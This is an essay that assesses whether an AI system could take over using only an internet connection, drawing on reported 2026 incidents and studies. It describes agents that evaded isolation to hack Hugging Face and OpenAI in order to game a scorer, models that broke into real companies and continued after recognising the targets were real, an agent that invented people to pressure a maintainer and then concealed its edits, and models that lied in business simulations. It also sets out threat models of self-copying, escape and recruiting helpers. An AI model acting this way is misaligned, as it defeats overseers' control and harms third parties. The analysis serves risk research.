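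OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have, to find out what the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared internal service, which became a message board. They also found a way onto the internet.

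Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next from the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Cotra made the computing estimates that Karnofsky used. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

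The agents used login details left exposed online and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face later pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### What the agents were after

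Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to get the answers, though in July Fortune (2026) described the break-in as an attempt to steal them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right one. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they took it to mean that an automatic scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

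The investigators had an AI system sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive. An agent could have more than one motive, and the system found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

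OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found its flag. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have submitted the flags they had worked out and received full marks.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this very rarely stopped them. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. But OpenAI quotes one agent that called the hacking "clearly unethical" and refused to take part.

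Karnofsky's argument assumes that a large population of AI systems would act together. Here hundreds of agents, most of them copies of one internal research model, did so without anyone asking them to and despite OpenAI's attempt to keep them apart. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the days the investigators studied.

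### How the attack ended

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all those the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

Agents began attacking OpenAI's own networks again on 13 July, but the company's security alert came only on 19 July, the day they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. As early as late May, a team inside the company had seen an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant these findings were. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day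 before the break-in. This supports Kraus's suggestion that AI monitors could catch other AI systems plotting.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Companies that hadn't noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

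In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real one. The model took login details from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then concluded that the internet it could access was fake.

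The third model, which Anthropic was using only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

These break-ins took much less skill than the one at Hugging Face. Claude mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. AISI's doubt about well-defended systems is reasonable, but an attacker can choose its targets, and many organisations are not well defended.

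Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and it describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The mistaken instructions make this account plausible for most of the runs. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real, although in two of its four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published the report.

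AISI then had its own incident during a cyber test, which it ran 122 times on seven models with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge to accept it. A human reviewer refused the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

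According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules, but agents also broke them in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its targets were real. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) uses the term "genie behavior" for this kind of conduct, in which a system carries out a request by means that nobody wanted. On the day of AISI's report, a second testing organisation disclosed more cases involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

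### How often does this happen?

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, one of the ten bad runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other nine involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, a rate of about one in five. The rates differ partly because Anthropic looked for successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Most of the remaining difference is probably because AISI had deliberately left the internet on, its task was hard, and the model with the most bad runs was a recent one. A single rate for "how often AI agents go rogue" would therefore mean very little, because so much depends on the model, the task and what the agent can access.

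All of these incidents happened during tests with some of the usual safeguards missing. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models. This is good news for customers, but less reassuring about whether a superintelligence would need only an internet connection, because developers test their newest and most capable models before release and have often done so with the safeguards off.

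### Harm, and what would have to follow it

None of the incidents killed anyone, and nobody has reported losses anywhere near the billions envisaged in the mildest version of the internet claim. But the agents at Hugging Face had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They could presumably have destroyed much of what was on those servers, and they didn't because it wouldn't have helped them with the test. An agent with the same skills and a different task might have. Software has now broken into a real company without a person directing it. How much damage it could do to a hospital or a power grid depends on how well those are defended, which none of these tests measured.

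To take over, a system would also have to survive people's attempts to stop it. In these incidents, people stopped the agents by fairly ordinary means: they cancelled login details, ended the test runs and refused a piece of code. The agents were running on their testers' computers, so they could run only as long as the testers let them. Anthropic says Claude never copied itself out of its test environment in the incidents the company found.

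To get out of its developer's reach, a system would need to copy itself to computers the developer doesn't control. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tested models on separate tasks that self-copying would require. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in a controlled setting doesn't mean a model could copy itself under real conditions.

The 60% average doesn't show how a model does on its worst step, which matters most for whether it can copy itself. If copying took five steps, like the plan in the story of Sable, a model with a 60% chance at each would complete all five on the first try only about 8% of the time, though further tries would help. But a model that always manages three of the steps and never manages the other two also averages 60%, and it would never get out, however often it tried.

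A copy would also need somewhere to run. The most capable models need many expensive, specialised chips, whose owners may notice if somebody else is using them. An escaped system would have to hide its use of the chips or pay for it, and paying may not be easy. In the Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 needed money for a phone number, tried several ways to get it, and failed.

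## Can it get money, and get people to act for it?

Mythos 5 couldn't buy a phone number, though a teenager with a debit card could have. On the Future of Life Institute page, Tegmark assumes that a superintelligence wouldn't have this problem, and that a "super-wealthy" one could get people to "unwittingly do its bidding". To do that, the system would have to earn or steal money, find people to hire, and persuade those who wouldn't do the job for money alone.

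In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI could get outside help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them "or even just asking". It wouldn't have to be equally good at all of these, since an AI with little money might be good at asking, and one that nobody likes might pay well.

### Earning money

To earn money, a system has to find something people will buy, sell it for more than it cost, avoid being cheated, and keep this up for months without losing track of what it is doing. It also needs somewhere to keep the money. Suppliers, customers and banks can all obstruct it.

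Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, uses a simulation called Vending-Bench to measure how well an AI agent can run a business. The agent operates a vending machine for a simulated year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, it starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments. It finds suppliers by searching the web, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to swindle it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the money left at the end.

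Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a newer test, where it competed on the same simulated street with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, more than five times Claude Opus 5's average. The comparison is rough because the estimate is for the standard test, not the competition between models.

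Opus 5 won partly by cheating. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers, and secretly cut its prices after promising its rivals it wouldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol had undercut its rivals first, after proposing a minimum price itself. In the earlier test, Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Dishonesty hasn't risen steadily from model to model, since Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as an improvement on its predecessors and the later Fable 5 as a step back.

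A simulated supplier can't sue anyone or warn other suppliers, so the test probably rewards lying more than a real market would. Real shops have had nearly the opposite problem. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In the first phase, it lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business.

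Newer models and better tools helped a lot. In the second phase, the weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Claudius expanded to New York and London. Among the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Giving it an AI boss was less useful. The boss, Seymour Cash, approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes spent the night writing to each other about "eternal transcendence".

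Claudius also remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, and it tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. When an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the boss, Claudius believed it and ended up announcing that a human employee was the new chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters did more damage to a similar setup in their newsroom. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and was soon ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

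Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the weakness may not last. Less than a year later, the same company produced the models that lied to make a profit in the simulation.

People are also increasingly willing to let AI run real businesses. By June 2026, the lunchroom fridge had led to AI-run stores and cafes, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But Claudius had a company's support. Anthropic never gave it a way to make payments, so a human checked every purchase, and humans also stocked the shelves and got it out of awkward deals.

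A system acting against its developer's wishes would have no company supporting it. In most countries, a bank must check a customer's identity before opening an account, and the law generally doesn't treat an AI system as a person who can own property, sign a contract or found a company. The system would therefore need a stolen identity or a human to act on its behalf. It could also use cryptocurrency, which anyone with the right secret key can spend, but exchanging large amounts for ordinary money usually requires an identity check.

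A superintelligence might find it easier to steal money than to earn it. The July break-ins suggest that the strongest models are at least as good at breaking into computer systems as at running a shop, and human thieves have already stolen very large sums in cryptocurrency over networks. A thief doesn't need customers, but would still have trouble with banks because it has to spend the money without getting caught.

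### Hiring people

The best-known case of an AI recruiting a human appeared in OpenAI's March 2023 account of GPT-4's risks. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. GPT-4 came up with a convincing lie, but the researchers had set up the task and did much of the work on the website for it. People often leave this out and retell the story as if GPT-4 had hired the worker by itself.

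By 2026 an agent could hire and pay people entirely through software. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world, opened on 1 February. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* quotes the homepage's pitch to agents, "AI needs your body", and says workers are paid in cryptocurrency. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) says the site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening.

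Very little work seems to have come of this. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes an early job that offered $40 for picking up a parcel. Thirty people applied, but nobody completed it. Ars Technica published an article in 2026 titled *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent*. Mehta and Deshkumar looked at the 303 jobs on public view on 20 February. The site listed 37 as completed, but showed no worker in any of the available places for 35 of those. The 303 jobs had room for 12,049 workers, and the study gives inconsistent figures for the share of places filled, 0.8% in one part and about 2.4% in another. One of the researchers tested the site by doing a job, which involved following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof, and was never paid.

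The market still looked thin in the spring. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May. Requesters had cancelled 531 of them. Removing advertisements and the like from the 981 left 779 real tasks. Only 72 of these had a label linking them to an agent or bot, and those 72 came from 20 names. Two rival sites had one listing between them. The paper counted listings, not finished jobs, so nobody has a reliable figure for how much work agents have bought there.

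The clearest evidence of completed physical work comes from the vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents made the business decisions, and for a fee, Andon Labs' staff could restock the machines or help with orders when an agent asked. The agents were paying people to move objects, but those people were running the experiment and knew who was asking and why.

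Workers on RentAHuman usually wouldn't know whether a person or software had hired them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 jobs had arrived through channels meant for software, though people can use those too. The site labelled all 99 as coming from a human. Tegmark's word "unwittingly" therefore already applies to anyone who takes one of these jobs, at least when it comes to who is employing them.

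Many of the tasks look innocent on their own. One automated system asked people to phone a public library and report back to a program, with no human reading the answers. An account named Clawdia wanted someone to hand a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The typical pay was $25. At that rate, Opus 5's simulated balance would pay for nearly 450 errands if it were real money. Errands cost much less than the robot factory in Lee's objection, so an agent would hardly need to be "super-wealthy" to buy them.

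An AI that hires people also has to check that they did the work, which it can't see for itself. Employers on RentAHuman asked for a photograph as proof in 37% of the tasks that YeckehZaare examined, and asked workers to prove their identity in 31%. But photographs can be faked, and an agent that customers can talk into selling snacks below cost might also pay for jobs that nobody did.

A system that can't pass a bank's identity check could use the same market to try to hire someone who can. Mehta and Deshkumar found eight listings for accounts in other people's names, including one that offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. They didn't establish that anyone handed over an account, and they attribute this kind of fraud to human operators using the site's software channels.

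*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal essay, argues that an agent gains all the physical abilities a human has by hiring humans, and that the chain from user to agent to worker makes it unclear who is responsible for a crime. The argument about responsibility is persuasive, but the one about abilities overstates what the agent gains. A hired driver can ask what is in the package, gossip about it, turn up late or call the police.

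Marketplaces could also stop some of this. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting suspicious jobs, such as checking for a request to continue the conversation on WhatsApp. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers judged only one of those harmless. However, a more careful poster could reword the request, and no rule about wording will catch a job that is harmless by itself.

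### Persuading people

Money won't get everyone to help, and a system may not have any. The best evidence on how well current models persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, AISI and two other universities. The study included four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

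In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A comparison group had a neutral chat with a model about something other than politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

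The human opponents were much better than the random internet users in most earlier studies. One group had come through a tournament that began with 1,154 people. Another was made up of 56 competitive debaters, including 4 world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

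| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which could easily be chance. No individual human was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems. (The lead in the last row is an estimate from the coaching experiment, where the models did slightly better than in the overall figures.)

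The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart, so a system would have lost little persuasive power by making things up.

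The fourth experiment involved real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI's increase totals about £325 across the 1,528 people who talked to it. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold if participants were giving their own savings.

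Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 rated the political positions again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants from the charity experiment got another £1 four and a half months later, the earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

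The participants had also agreed to take part in paid online studies, so they were willing to read long messages from a stranger, which most people would not do. All the conversations were in text, where a model can use its speed, and a voice or a face might favour the human. Experienced salespeople might do better than the canvassers, and friends and relatives have an advantage that nobody tested.

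People can form relationships with a model too. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the reaction surprised OpenAI researchers, and that the company had replaced the model partly because it flattered people too much. They stress that GPT-4o wasn't trying to gather supporters, and ask what a smarter system could do if it tried.

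They are arguing for a conclusion, and the protesters asked a company to bring back a product, as people do with other discontinued products. This took little effort and broke no law. But the protesters wanted a particular AI system to keep running. If a misaligned system needed its developer to hesitate before switching it off, attached users would be useful to it, even if none of them knew it was misaligned or would ever do anything dangerous.

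### How many helpers, and how much would they know?

Giving 21 pence more to charity is very different from helping a machine hurt people. Participants in the experiments had no strong reason to resist, the cause was respectable, and they faced no consequences if they were wrong. Someone asked by a stranger to commit a serious crime has strong reasons to refuse, and 25 more facts may not persuade them. None of the experiments measured anything like this, so we can't infer from a model's lead over debating champions how well it would recruit criminals.

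Defenders of the internet claim can reply that a system might need only a few recruits. Yudkowsky and Soares think "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab" might be enough. A system that can hold millions of conversations at once doesn't need to persuade most people, because it can look for the rare person who says yes. If one person in 100,000 would knowingly help with something terrible, a system that approached ten million people would find about 100 of them.

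But some of the people who refused might report the conversation, which would help the defenders. If one in 1,000 of them did, there would be about 10,000 reports, or 100 for every recruit. Both this rate and the recruitment rate are invented, and the real ones could be very different. Still, an open search for accomplices will produce far more reports than accomplices unless nearly everyone who refuses stays silent. A system would have to choose people carefully, perhaps by getting to know them over months before asking for anything. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that it may be unable to reach the people it wants, because many platforms check who their users are.

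Tegmark's version avoids most of this, because his helpers don't know what they are helping with. People can do terrible things without knowing it. The two women who smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017 said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video. Whoever recruited them only had to persuade them that the job was harmless, which is much easier than persuading someone to kill, and much closer to what models have already managed with suppliers and odd-job workers.

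AI can also mislead crowds by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that hundreds of people turned up for a nonexistent Halloween parade because of text an AI system had written, although nobody had asked the system to gather a crowd.

Deceiving helpers has its own limits, though. The plot in Kuala Lumpur depended on people who knew what they were doing, and who had obtained the poison and trained the women. An AI system that used only unwitting helpers would have to divide the plan into steps that each look innocent, including the one where the dangerous thing is put together. It would then have to coordinate people who misread instructions, ask questions and sometimes don't turn up. In AISI's July test, even invented people didn't get the agent's code past a human reviewer.

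Skilled helpers are harder to fool than unskilled ones. A courier can't know what is in a sealed box, but a biologist will probably have some idea of what she is growing. Larger projects also give people more chances to work out what is going on, as Lee argued about the robot factory, and an AI that needed people to run its power stations and chip factories would need a great many of them for years. A few paid or deceived helpers could plausibly be enough for a deadly attack, but a lasting takeover with so few is much less plausible. The number needed for an attack depends on how much of the production other people's machines can handle from written instructions.

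## Can it turn designs into physical things?

In the boldest version of the claim that an internet connection is enough, a superintelligence needs few people and no new factories. It designs something new, orders the parts online, and gets an automated laboratory or an unwitting helper to assemble them. The product can make copies of itself, so the superintelligence doesn't have to apply for permits or hire workers.

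The scenario comes from a chapter that Yudkowsky (2008) wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. *Contra EY*, a blog post that disputes the idea, quotes a later version in which the AI emails designs to a firm that makes proteins to order (proteins are large molecules that carry out most of the functions of living cells). The AI then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins that arrive. The mixture forms a crude microscopic factory, which builds better machinery. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" because he expects a real superintelligence to think of something better.

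Most of this is ordinary business. Firms make proteins to order, and people mix things for money. The unproven step is getting from the proteins to the factory. Nobody has designed a set of molecules that assemble themselves into a machine for making other machines, and doing so is very different from designing a molecule that does one job.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the leap in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by pointing to microscopic factories that already exist. Algae run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day, and every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from genetic instructions. Evolution reached these designs through small accidental changes, each of which had to be useful by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a designer who can plan ahead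 to do much better, and they think the engineering looks "mostly like a cognitive challenge". They say their argument doesn't depend on this guess, and their story of Sable doesn't use such machines.

Algae prove that self-copying machines are possible. They are much weaker evidence about how long it would take to design a new kind, or how many failures the designer would have to learn from. That depends on the separate steps, and a network connection helps with some of them much more than others:

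| Step | What AI can do remotely in 2026 | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Propose molecules and rank them | Data from earlier experiments |
| Ordering | Choose a supplier and send a file | Money, an identity and a willing supplier |
| Making | Direct robots in some laboratories | Materials, and people to handle them and fix problems |
| Testing | Analyse results and plan the next round | Instruments, and time for the experiment to run |
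| Scaling | Plan production | Factories, or a product that copies itself |

### Designing the parts

Yudkowsky's claim to have been right is strongest on design. He recalls that early critics doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how a protein folds into its working shape without planet-sized computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then did so for many proteins without such computers. But Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. AlphaFold saved people many experiments by learning from those they had already done. A system designing a kind of machine that nobody has built would have no such data to learn from.

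General-purpose models can now run much of the design process. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed small proteins to latch onto 15 targets, which is how many medicines work. Staff wrote a long prompt, supplied specialised software and computing power, approved some access requests and placed the orders. Claude did the rest of the design, and two outside laboratories made and tested the results. Of 1,320 designs, 354 worked, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was about 23% to 35%, depending on the model and set-up, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field.

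Claude had already screened the designs by computer, but most still failed, and it took laboratory tests to find out which. A company looking for one good molecule can easily accept this, because it can order 30 and keep the best, but it is a serious problem for a machine whose parts must all work together. If each of ten parts independently had a 35% chance of working, all ten would work in about one attempt in 36,000. With 300 parts, each 99% likely to work, the whole machine would still have only about a 5% chance of working the first time.

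A superintelligence would presumably have a better success rate, and it could design parts to tolerate one another's faults. It could also test the parts separately and throw out the failures before assembling anything, as engineers do, but then it would have to wait for the laboratory to run the tests.

A month later, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) made the larger claim that Claude had found an unknown system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News, 950 agents searched a huge database for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 enzymes of one type and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

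Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that this was "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished research. He had shared drafts and analyses with Claude through a private account. He suggested that either his work had ended up in the model's training or people had steered the search more than the announcement implied. He thought the second explanation more plausible, and said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken anything. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied training on users' transcripts. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

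If Mestre is right about the steering, Claude did less of the hardest part, which is deciding where to look. Even by Anthropic's account, the agents found something that already existed in nature. Nobody knows yet what it does, and the work had not been peer reviewed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that Anthropic says humans do all the work in its laboratory. The case is good evidence that agents can search biological data quickly, but it has little bearing on whether they could invent machinery.

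### Ordering and making

A protein design is a string of letters, so sending it to a supplier takes almost no time. The buyer still needs money and an identity, which current AI agents struggle to get, and an address where somebody will accept the parcel. The supplier can also refuse the order, and many firms that make genetic material check both the customer and what they are ordering.

A cloud laboratory, where customers control robots through software, removes the need to have a parcel delivered. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory to make a well-studied protein more cheaply. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best cost 40% less per gram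 of protein than the previous record. The preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, adds that the yield rose by 27%.

This is a real but narrow example of software getting physical work done through a network. It involved a single protein and a single production process that scientists had studied for years. People handled the materials and improved the procedures. OpenAI and Ginkgo also had to add a program that checked every experiment before it ran, because a model can write an experiment that looks sensible but that the robots can't perform. Buntz (2026) cautions against giving the AI all the credit in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*.

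Once GPT-5 had a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to set the record, or about three weeks a round. These reactions can give results the same day, so most of that time presumably went on preparation, queues and repairs. A model that thought a thousand times faster would have saved little of it, though a better-organised laboratory might have saved a lot.

Where there are no suitable robots, somebody has to do the work by hand. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that robots aren't "really close" to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. The mail-order scenario therefore depends on how well a person can do laboratory work from an AI's instructions.

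Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that model the work of making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could use language models. That half had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Both groups received training only in safety and how to use a language model.

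In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

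AI users did get further before they failed, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The models dated from mid-2025 and are now far behind the best. The participants also had to know what to ask, whereas a superintelligence could watch a helper through a phone camera and correct each mistake. It could hire a trained technician instead, although someone with training would be harder to fool. We therefore can't infer from the trial how well a superintelligence would do. The trial does show that a model can do very well on written biology tests without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory, so test scores alone are poor evidence for the mail-order scenario.

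### The dispute over nanofactories

Even excellent helpers couldn't build a microscopic factory if nobody could work out how to make one. Yudkowsky's later version of the scenario ends with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines that run on sunlight and air. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a computational physicist writing as titotal (2023) found that Yudkowsky had apparently coined the phrase, and looked for the real research behind it.

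The research goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed building objects by moving atoms or small molecules into exact positions. His followers liked diamond and similar materials because these are stiff enough to hold everything steady. In the early 2000s the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn simple gases into products with every atom in its place. The group hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

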